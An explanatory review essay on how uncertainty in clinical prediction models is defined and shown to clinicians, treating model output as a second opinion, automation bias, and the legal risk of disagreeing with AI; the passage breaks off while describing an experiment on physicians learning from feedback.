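# Communicating uncertainty in machine-learning predictions to clinicians: the second-opinion framing and its limits

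## What does it mean for a medical prediction to be uncertain?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate how likely that patient is to have, or to develop, a medical condition. These facts, called predictors, may be an age, a blood pressure and a smoking history, or all the pixels of a scan. Developers build the model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. Some use classical statistics such as logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Others use machine-learning methods such as neural networks. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, report that thousands of new models appear each year and judge the vast majority unfit for clinical use. One widely used model is QRISK3, with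 which British general practitioners estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they consider prescribing a statin.

Even a good model is wrong about some patients, and a doctor can't tell which ones from the prediction alone. Many researchers therefore want the software to show how uncertain each prediction is, so that the doctor can weigh it as a second opinion. But "uncertain" has more than one meaning, and a doctor who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion about a patient.

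A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the probability that something will happen later. Kompa, Snoek and Beam point out in *Second opinion needed* (2021) that both estimate the same statistical quantity, the probability of an outcome given the patient's predictors, but that clinicians interpret and use the two very differently. A biopsy can often settle a doubtful diagnosis within days, while nothing can settle today whether a patient will be alive in five years.

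### A probability near 50%, and a probability that will not hold still

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dying within five years. This figure is the *predicted probability*. A doctor can explain it by saying that of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 will die in that time and 70 will not. Nobody knows which group this patient belongs to, so the number already expresses uncertainty. In this first sense a prediction is most uncertain at 50% and least uncertain near 0% or 100%. (For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.09 at 90%.)

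The second sense, *predictive uncertainty*, is how far the 30% estimate for one patient could be off, or how much it would change with other training data. If the developers had collected data from different patients, the model might have returned 12% or 55% instead. A few tools display this uncertainty. CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval shows how uncertain the risk estimate is, but it does not narrow down whether the patient will recover reasonably well.

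Kompa and colleagues show the difference with two heart patients. They took a public dataset on heart disease, with predictors such as age, sex, smoking status, cholesterol and blood pressure, and used bootstrapping to draw 1,000 new datasets from it at random. Bootstrapping usually draws patients with replacement, so some appear more than once in a new dataset and others not at all. They then fitted a logistic regression to each dataset, which gave them 1,000 risk estimates for each patient. The first patient's mean risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the second's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. (One sentence of the article swaps the two patients, but the standard deviations and the figure's caption support the order given here.) If the estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, 95% of them fall between about 40% and 70% for the first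 patient, and between about 35% and 95% for the second.

The two senses rank these patients in opposite order. The first patient's predicted probability is closer to 50%, but the second patient's prediction has more predictive uncertainty, and Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about the second patient before making a decision. A doctor who saw only "55%" and "65%" would have no reason to suspect that the second prediction was uncertain in this way.

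The instability depends heavily on how many patients the developers had data on. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, built a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, first from 40,830 patients and then from a random 500 of them. They bootstrapped both versions. With the full data, a patient whose estimated risk was 20% received estimates between 15% and 25% across the resampled models. With 500 patients, the estimates for a patient at the same 20% ran from about 0% to 80%. The usual summary of performance, the c-statistic, did not reveal this difference. It is the share of pairs of patients (one who died, one who survived) in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died, and it was 0.80 with the full data and 0.82 with 500 patients.

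An estimate can also depend on modelling decisions, and an interval that reflects only the sampling of patients does not include this uncertainty. In a study of heart-disease prediction in English primary care, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, the researchers varied routine decisions such as which predictors to include and how to handle missing data. Individual risks changed considerably, and population-level measures again did not reveal it. Extrapolating to the whole of England, the researchers estimated that 3.8 million patients could be wrongly classified as needing a statin, depending mostly on whether the model accounts for changes in the rate of heart disease over time.

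Instability does not always matter. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an estimated risk of 20% had a resampled range of 10% to 30%, but the cut-off for high risk was 8%, so every estimate in the range put the child in the high-risk group. In practice, instability often matters only when the range crosses the *decision threshold*, the probability of disease above which acting has a better expected result than not acting.

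### Calibration

A model's prediction can be stable and still be wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of having a condition. If about 30 of them turn out to have it, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 50 do, the model underestimates the risk. Riley and colleagues (2025) give an example of underestimation in a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. When researchers tested it on new patients, those with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk of somewhere between 25% and 45%.

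Calibration is a property of groups, so it gives a doctor limited information about an individual patient. In the heart-attack data, about 7% of patients died, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 7% would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless. A better model can have a milder form of the same fault if its predictions match the observed frequencies in the whole population but not among, say, older women. Riley and colleagues (2023) suspect that calibration within ever finer groups may be unattainable without enormous amounts of data.

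### Chance, missing knowledge and unfamiliar patients

Machine-learning researchers also sort uncertainty by its cause. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or chance, and more training data would not remove it. *The role of trustworthy and reliable AI for multiple sclerosis* gives the example of blood pressure, which varies within one person with stress, activity, the time of day and how the nurse takes it. Adding more patients to the training data would not make a single reading from this patient any less noisy.

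*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. Kompa and colleagues give the example of situs inversus, in which the internal organs lie in mirror image. A model that locates organs on MRI scans may have had no such patient in its training data. Its output for such a patient should carry high uncertainty even if the scan is sharp. Much more common traits can have a similar effect if few people in the training data have them. Riley and colleagues (2025) cite work by Fanconi and colleagues on patients starting chemotherapy, in which risk estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

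The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than their definitions suggest. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* takes the strict view that neither a better model nor a human could reduce aleatoric uncertainty. That seems right only if the human has the same inputs as the model. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* allows that a more reliable test or another source of information can reduce it, and a doctor at the bedside often has such a source. In the heart-attack model, data from 40,830 patients made the estimates very stable, but the eight predictors explained only about 21% of the variation in who died. Riley and colleagues count the other 79% as irreducible, which is true for a model with those eight predictors, but a ninth might well explain some of it.

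*Dataset shift* is a difference between the patients or equipment that produced a model's training data and those it is used with. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) lists dependence on particular scanners among the barriers to routine use of Paige Prostate, a system for detecting prostate cancer in digitised tissue slides. A different scanner may produce images unlike any in the model's training data. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the relation between predictors and disease stays the same, as when a model moves to a hospital with an older population. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same as before. Bootstrapping accounts poorly for any of these shifts, because even 1,000 resamples of one hospital's records contain no patients from another, so a narrow interval can be misleading at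 a new hospital.

What a doctor should do about an uncertain prediction depends on why it is uncertain. A system might show "60% malignant" for two patients with suspicious moles. The first mole is of a familiar type that proves malignant in six cases out of ten. More training data would not help, so the doctor should accept the 60% risk and decide about a biopsy on that basis. The second mole is of a type almost absent from the training data, and the 60% is close to a guess. Here the doctor should look for more information or ask a colleague, and perhaps disregard the figure. Hekler and Buettner make the same distinction between accepting a risk and gathering data or consulting an expert. They complain that most clinical systems combine both kinds of uncertainty into one *confidence score*, a figure or label that shows how sure the system is but need not be a true probability. Heatmaps that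 mark "difficult" regions of a scan have the same fault. The marked regions often reflect gaps in the training data, but doctors take them for medically ambiguous tissue.

Showing the two kinds of uncertainty separately on a screen would help, but the separation would be inexact. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* notes that noisy data also make it harder to find the right model, so uncertainty from noise adds to uncertainty about the model, and collecting more data can reduce both.

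### Trust, reliance and automation bias

How a prediction affects the patient depends on what the clinician does with it, and researchers distinguish the clinician's trust in the system from their reliance on it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, adopt an older definition of *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the actual use of the system's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, warns that clinicians' reliance may change while the confidence they report stays the same. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, blurs the distinction by describing appropriate reliance as a state in which the clinician's confidence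 tracks the system's reliability. That describes well-judged trust, which a questionnaire could measure without showing whether anyone followed bad advice.

Suppose a dermatologist judges a mole benign, but the model then classifies it as malignant. If she changes her mind and the mole is benign, she has followed the model when it was wrong, which is *overreliance*. If she keeps her view and the mole is malignant, she has rejected the model when it was right, which is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. No blanket policy achieves it. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who always follows it repeats its 10 mistakes, and one who always ignores it disregards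 its 90 correct answers. Raising or lowering trust in every case only reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

These definitions are awkward because they judge decisions by their outcomes. A doctor who follows a well-calibrated 90% prediction has usually decided sensibly, but she will count as overreliant in the one case out of ten where the prediction turns out wrong. The definitions also fit diagnosis better than prognosis. A mole is either malignant or not, but a patient's survival doesn't show whether a predicted 30% risk of death was right.

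*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It is one cause of overreliance, though a careful doctor can be misled without it. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, distinguishes two resulting errors, following incorrect advice (commission) and failing to act because no prompt appeared (omission). The agency adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a guide to clinical reasoning and decision making with AI, describes the opposite tendency, aversion bias, as scepticism towards a system despite strong evidence that it performs well. For instance, an experienced clinician may prefer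 methods she already knows.

Dataset shift and automation bias are most dangerous together. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that is given a kind of case absent from its training data and returns a confident estimate of low cancer risk. The busy clinician, who has seen the system be right many times, stops considering alternatives. A visible warning of high uncertainty should help here, and Kompa and colleagues expect such warnings to teach physicians when to accept a model's predictions. Better calculations of uncertainty cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how people behave. It has to be tested by studying whether showing clinicians how uncertain a prediction is moves them towards appropriate reliance.

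## In what sense is a model's output a second opinion?

Researchers use the phrase "second opinion" for two different arrangements. In the first, a model's output shows that its estimate is uncertain, which gives the doctor a reason to consult a human colleague, so two people examine the doubtful case. In the second, the doctor forms her own view and treats the model's output as the colleague's answer. She may then be the only person who examines the case, and the output has to provide whatever a colleague would have contributed.

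### Uncertainty as a reason to ask a colleague

Physicians who see an unusual case commonly admit that they are unsure and ask someone else. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical software should prompt the same step. If a model can flag an uncertain prediction, the clinician can seek more expertise or collect more data before deciding. Kompa and colleagues noted in 2021 that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to withhold an answer. They compare such models to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely point of landfall. Officials plan evacuations using the cone of other possible paths, and with only a single point, they would know much less about where to prepare.

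The argument assumes that another doctor can help with the cases in which the model is uncertain. This is often true, but the same cases aren't always hard for doctors and models. A scan of mirror-image organs, for instance, may be hard for a model and easy for a radiologist. A model can also return a stable, confident grade for a photograph on which experienced doctors disagree.

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues trained models to predict disagreement among doctors directly. Such disagreement is common. They cite a study of 280 referred patients in which the referring diagnosis matched the final one exactly in 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. In tuberculosis screening, radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%.

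Their data were photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The scale runs from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient at grade 3 or above needs to see a specialist. One to three doctors graded most of the photographs. For each photograph with more than one grade, the researchers calculated a disagreement score, 1 − Σ*p*², where each *p* is the share of doctors who chose a particular grade. If two doctors choose grade 1 and one chooses grade 3, the score is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. This is the probability that two of the photograph's grades, drawn at random with replacement, differ. A second score, the variance, gives more weight to large differences between grades.

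One way to predict the disagreement score for a new photograph is to train an ordinary classifier on the doctors' grades and measure how spread out its predicted probabilities are. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model to predict directly from the photograph whether the score is high or low. They proved that the classifier method is biased whenever doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor gives the first group grade 1 and the second group grade 3. A classifier that receives only the photograph will predict 50% for each grade, which looks like maximum disagreement even though the doctors agreed about every patient. A model trained on the disagreement scores would correctly predict a score of zero.

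In general, if *O* is everything the doctors knew and *X* is the photograph, the direct model estimates the average of *U*(*P*(grade | *O*)) over patients who share the photograph *X*, where *U* is the disagreement score. The classifier route gives *U*(*P*(grade | *X*)), which averages the probabilities before scoring them. Because *U* is concave, the second quantity is never smaller than the first (Jensen's inequality). The gap equals the variance in the doctors' grade probabilities due to information that isn't in the photograph, summed over the grades.

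The direct models had a modest practical advantage over the classifiers. Raghu and colleagues used the AUC, which equals the c-statistic for a yes-or-no target, to measure how well each model separated high-disagreement photographs from low-disagreement ones. The best direct model reached 78.1%, against 76.6% for the best classifier. When the target was the variance, the figures were 74.8% and 70.6%.

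A patient needs to know whether a more careful diagnosis would differ from the one she received, and disagreement among doctors is only a proxy for that. The researchers therefore also used a smaller set of photographs that had typically received more than ten grades each, mostly from specialists. Three doctors had also discussed each photograph and agreed on a final grade. The direct models predicted whether the majority grade would differ from this final grade with an AUC of about 80% to 81%, and the classifiers reached 78% to 79%. The researchers also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades lay from the final one. The direct models reproduced this ranking as well as the grades of about five doctors per photograph did, and the classifiers did as well as the grades of about four.

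A clinic that cannot afford five graders per patient could use such a model to choose which photographs a second doctor should look at. The experiment did not test whether patients chosen this way would receive better diagnoses. Because the model is trained to predict disagreement among doctors, a photograph about which they all make the same mistake gets a disagreement score of zero, and the model learns to treat it as an easy case.

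### The model as the colleague

When a model provides the second opinion, its answer has to be combined with the doctor's. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* calls this the peer model, because the doctor and the algorithm work on the same task, and describes two versions. In one, a formula combines the two opinions. If a doctor puts the probability of melanoma at 80% and the algorithm puts it at 40%, equal weighting gives 60%. In the other, the doctor treats the algorithm's recommendation as a second medical opinion and decides how much weight to give it.

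In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma detection, experienced clinicians described consulting an AI tool in the few cases where they were still unsure after using their own judgement. They compared this to asking a colleague, but some saw the software as an expert because of its large training set, others as a peer, and others as less expert than themselves.

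A human colleague normally looks at the case independently, can answer questions about her reasoning, can find out more about the patient, and accepts some responsibility for her advice. A model does most of these things less well.

Agreement between a doctor and a model is informative to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each misclassifies 10 of every 100 moles as benign or malignant. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one mole in 100, and they will disagree about 18. If they share most of their mistakes, they might both be wrong about six and disagree about eight. The doctor is equally accurate in both cases, but agreement with the model is far less reassuring in the second.

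A model is likely to share some of a doctor's mistakes. Many models learn from labels that doctors supplied. Raghu and colleagues note that individual doctors tend to give lower retinopathy grades than a panel does after discussion. A model trained on individual grades can learn the same tendency and may then confirm a doctor's underestimate. Doctor and model also often work from the same image, so a poor scan can mislead both. Human colleagues share mistakes too, especially if they trained together, so the difference is one of degree. But a hospital can ask a colleague from elsewhere, while two hospitals that run the same software will get the same answer for the same image.

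A colleague can also explain why she disagrees, and the doctor can then judge whether her reason is good. Developers try to provide similar explanations, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the output. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Of the 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. A highlighted region doesn't answer questions a doctor would ask a colleague, such as why the patient's fever made no difference. A chatbot can, but that may not be enough. The review cites a study by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning,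 even though the chatbot on its own outperformed them.

A doctor usually knows more about the patient than a model does. The doctors who graded retinas could have access to medical histories, family histories and symptoms, while the models that Raghu and colleagues built had only the photographs. Not every model has this limitation, since developers can add a patient's records to the input. A colleague who gives an opinion over the phone may also know very little about the patient, but she can ask for whatever is missing. Many models accept only a fixed set of inputs and will produce an answer even when those inputs leave out the decisive fact.

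Responsibility is harder to share with software than with a colleague. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to an AI system, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility, and AI systems do none of these. A colleague who gives a careless opinion has to answer for it. If a model's output is faulty, the patient might have a claim against the developer or the hospital, but neither examined her case.

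### Is disagreement with a model disagreement with a peer?

Philosophers have written a lot about what people should do when someone equally competent disagrees with them. Grote and Berens brought this work into the discussion of medical AI. They write that peer disagreement occurs when two equally competent parties in some field disagree about a proposition (quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*), and they ask how much weight a clinician should then give to an algorithm's diagnosis. Under the equal-weight view, a well-known position in epistemology, she should give a peer's judgement as much weight as her own. This would support averaging the 80% and the 40% above.

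A model and a doctor with the same overall accuracy may not be peers on a particular case. A model and a dermatologist may each be right about 90% of moles, yet the model may do much worse on a rare type that hardly appears in its training data. The dermatologist should give the model less weight on that type, though on a common type it may be more accurate than she is. She can't tell from average accuracy which situation she is in, but a good measure of predictive uncertainty for each patient would help. This is probably the best reason to attach such a measure to a model used as a second opinion. The doctor and the model may also have different evidence. If the doctor has felt a lump that isn't in the model's input, their disagreement may simply reflect that missing fact, and averaging their judgments would discard it.

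*The Deception of Certainty* considers a worse case, in which a machine-learning result contradicts established medical methods and the physician cannot check it. She is then like a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to judge between them. The article concedes that nobody knows how often this will happen.

Bioethicists still debate clinician-AI disagreement, the subject of *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). One proposal is that clinicians should defer to a system that outperforms them. Another is that they should be free to overrule it, particularly when they cannot verify its output. Neither would produce appropriate reliance as a blanket policy, because clinicians who always deferred would follow the system even when they knew better, and clinicians who were free to overrule it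 could also do so when they were wrong.

In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) summarise a third proposal, the "rule of disagreement", which they develop in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The physician makes a diagnosis and the machine then gives its own. She can go ahead if the two agree, and can consult another physician if they don't. Kempt and Nagel argue that disagreement puts an extra burden on the physician to justify her decision, whether she sticks to her view or changes it, and that a second human can help her to meet it. The rule joins the two meanings of "second opinion", since the model provides one and its disagreement prompts the physician to ask for another.

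Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so agreement with a machine needs justification too. The example of the 100 moles supports them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor and the model agree about 82 moles and are wrong about one of those. If they share most of their mistakes, they agree about 92 and are wrong about six. The rule of disagreement would then send fewer patients to another physician (eight instead of 18) and let more errors through. The rule works best with a model whose mistakes differ from the doctor's, and a hospital would have to measure that before relying on it. A hospital could also send a random sample of the agreed cases to another physician as a partial remedy.

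### Should the doctor judge first?

The rule of disagreement only makes sense if the physician forms her opinion first. Kempt and Nagel worry that she might look at the machine's diagnosis beforehand and work backwards to a matching one. Agreement between the two diagnoses would then carry almost no information. As a technical solution, they suggest a purely reactive system, which gives its diagnosis only in response to hers.

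The little direct evidence on performance, however, favours showing clinicians the model's advice first. Only one of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues compared the two orders, and clinicians working with AI did better in it when they received the advice before making their own assessment. This may be because people hold on to a judgement once they have made it. The review also mentions deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial view, so patients' outcomes did not change. If the model is more accurate than the doctor, anything that makes her follow it more often will improve her average performance. Showing the advice first could do harm with a weaker model or in a hospital with different patients, and one study is too little to settle the matter.

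Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, examined what happens when the doctor judges first. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging read mammograms from 112 examinations. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of suspicion that ran from 1 to 5 in this study, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Category 4 or above usually leads doctors to consider a biopsy. Four weeks later, the residents reread the same images with access to their earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI system, which rated each breast from "no findings" to "high suspicion".

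The residents changed their category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Of the 216 category changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts and 80 took the resident further away.

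The results were more encouraging at the biopsy threshold. When the experts placed a reading in category 4 or above, the residents did too 82.3% of the time, up from 72.0%, and agreement on less suspicious readings did not fall. However, the experts' opinion is not proof of cancer, and the study did not compare the readings with tissue results.

The residents had to give a reason for every change. When they changed only their confidence, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" in 83.4% of cases and said in only 5.5% that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues see a risk of passive reassurance and advise against presenting AI to trainees as an authoritative second opinion. However, the 83.4% figure is hard to interpret because the only other choice was "other/unclear", so a resident who felt surer because the software agreed with her had no option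 that fitted.

More importantly, no group read the images a second time without AI. People may become more confident, or correct some of their mistakes, just because they look again. The direction of the changes suggests that the software had some influence. When it reported high suspicion, residents raised their category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. When it reported no findings, they lowered it 67 times and raised it 12 times. But a careful second look without help would probably produce part of this pattern too, since the software is likely to flag breasts with obvious abnormalities. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign some residents to a second reading without AI.

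### The legal cost of disagreeing

A doctor can treat a model's output as advice only if free to reject it, but rejecting it may increase the doctor's legal risk. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reports on a series of experiments with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the main study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often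 the AI made mistakes.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer that the radiologist missed. The radiologist therefore gained little protection when the AI had made the same mistake, and was considerably worse off when it had been right.

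Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of scans it labels normal that are abnormal) reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right.

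Several of the same researchers then tested whether the order of reading matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it first without AI and then again with it. The two versions differed in both the order and the number of readings, so the study cannot show which of these lowered the share. For hospitals, reading first without AI may protect radiologists in court, but the additional reading takes time, and the one study of performance favoured seeing the advice first.

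Doctors other than radiologists also face this risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

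All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. US adults gave rejecting it an average rating of 4.74 and accepting it 5.45. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings (5.16 and 5.03), and Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors keep their discretion in such cases. But a physician who rejects non-standard advice gives the standard dose, which itself raises her rating, so that comparison mixes two effects. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is more informative. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. In both comparisons, US adults rated the same treatment about 0.4 points lower when it went against the AI's advice. The results were less consistent in the German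 samples, where physicians gave clearly lower ratings for going against the AI only when the dose given was non-standard, and the lay group only when it was standard.

These judgements are about short written cases, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and discusses the evidence. Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors in England do not have a duty to adopt a system just because it is more accurate on average. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

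Doctors may change their behaviour before courts settle any of this. A radiologist who thinks an AI's warning is a false alarm can order another scan or record her disagreement. An unnecessary scan costs money and makes the patient anxious, but it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If she overrides the warning and is wrong, the AI's output becomes evidence against her. This legal risk lowers her threshold for ordering a scan, perhaps well below the one that would be best for her patients. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes one of the researchers, Grayson Baird, as saying that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI at all.

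Showing the model's uncertainty could ease this pressure or add to it. The experiments on error rates suggest that jurors forgive a doctor more readily when they know that the AI makes mistakes, so a warning marked as uncertain might make it easier for her to disagree. A warning displayed with 97% confidence could make it harder, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury that figure. But those error rates described the system as a whole, and jurors may react differently to a figure about the patient who was harmed.

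## When do clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore right advice?

Uncertainty displays are meant to help clinicians recognise when a model is likely to be wrong. Most of the experiments below indicate how much clinicians need that help, because they gave clinicians only an answer, such as a category or a mark on a scan, without the model's uncertainty. Clinicians often accepted wrong answers, and they also rejected answers that were better than their own.

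### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category for how suspicious it looked. Beside each mammogram was a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

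Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. More experienced readers were more accurate, but even the very experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

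These figures compare accuracy after correct suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, not accuracy with and without AI. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. If they would have been about as accurate alone as the residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues (46.6%), correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different images.

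The suggestions probably came without any measure of confidence. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch says that showing the probability of each output is one way to reduce automation bias.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists each read the same 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The radiologists were looking for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The AI, a commercial program, outlined suspected aneurysms, and the study doesn't mention a confidence score beside the outlines. On ten of the scans, the program had outlined something harmless, such as a loop in an artery.

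The readers rated each location from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). For the false findings, the three residents gave a rating of 1 in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. Three board-certified radiologists gave 18 ratings of 1 without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three neuroradiology specialists gave 19 both times.

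The software also helped the residents considerably. They found 69% of the true aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital might accept some unnecessary scans in return, but false findings would be far more common in ordinary practice, because few patients have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% do, and that the software marks 91.2% of those patients and 16.5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it would then mark about 18 who have an aneurysm and 162 who don't, so only about one marked patient in ten would have one. (Kim and colleagues put it at one in nine.)

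Software can also mislead a doctor by marking nothing. Kim and colleagues did not test this, although many of their readers trusted the software to miss very little. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists in another experiment typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cases. Some may have missed the cancer because they hardly examined it, rather than because they saw it and dismissed it.

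*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) also reports overreliance, but the software in this study did show its confidence, so the effect of advice alone cannot be determined from the results. Eight pathologists classified 115 slides of larynx tissue, with and without AI, on a scale from normal tissue to invasive cancer. The software gave its own classification, a confidence score in per cent and a label of high or low confidence. The pathologists recognised 88.8% of cancers with the software, up from 82.7% without it.

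The pathologists still missed the cancer in 35 of 312 AI-assisted readings, and in 19 of these the software had missed it too. All 19 involved the same six slides, and the software had labelled its confidence as low on every one. Only five of the 19 are clear cases of overreliance, in which the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI. In the other 14, the pathologist had also missed it without AI.

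### Does experience teach doctors when to doubt a model?

Doctors who use a model every day will see some of its mistakes and may learn from them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI label described 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, with no indication of how sure the system was. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

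In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20). The physicians' average rating was too high for the "highly sensitive" group, at 69.5, and about right for the other group, at 51.

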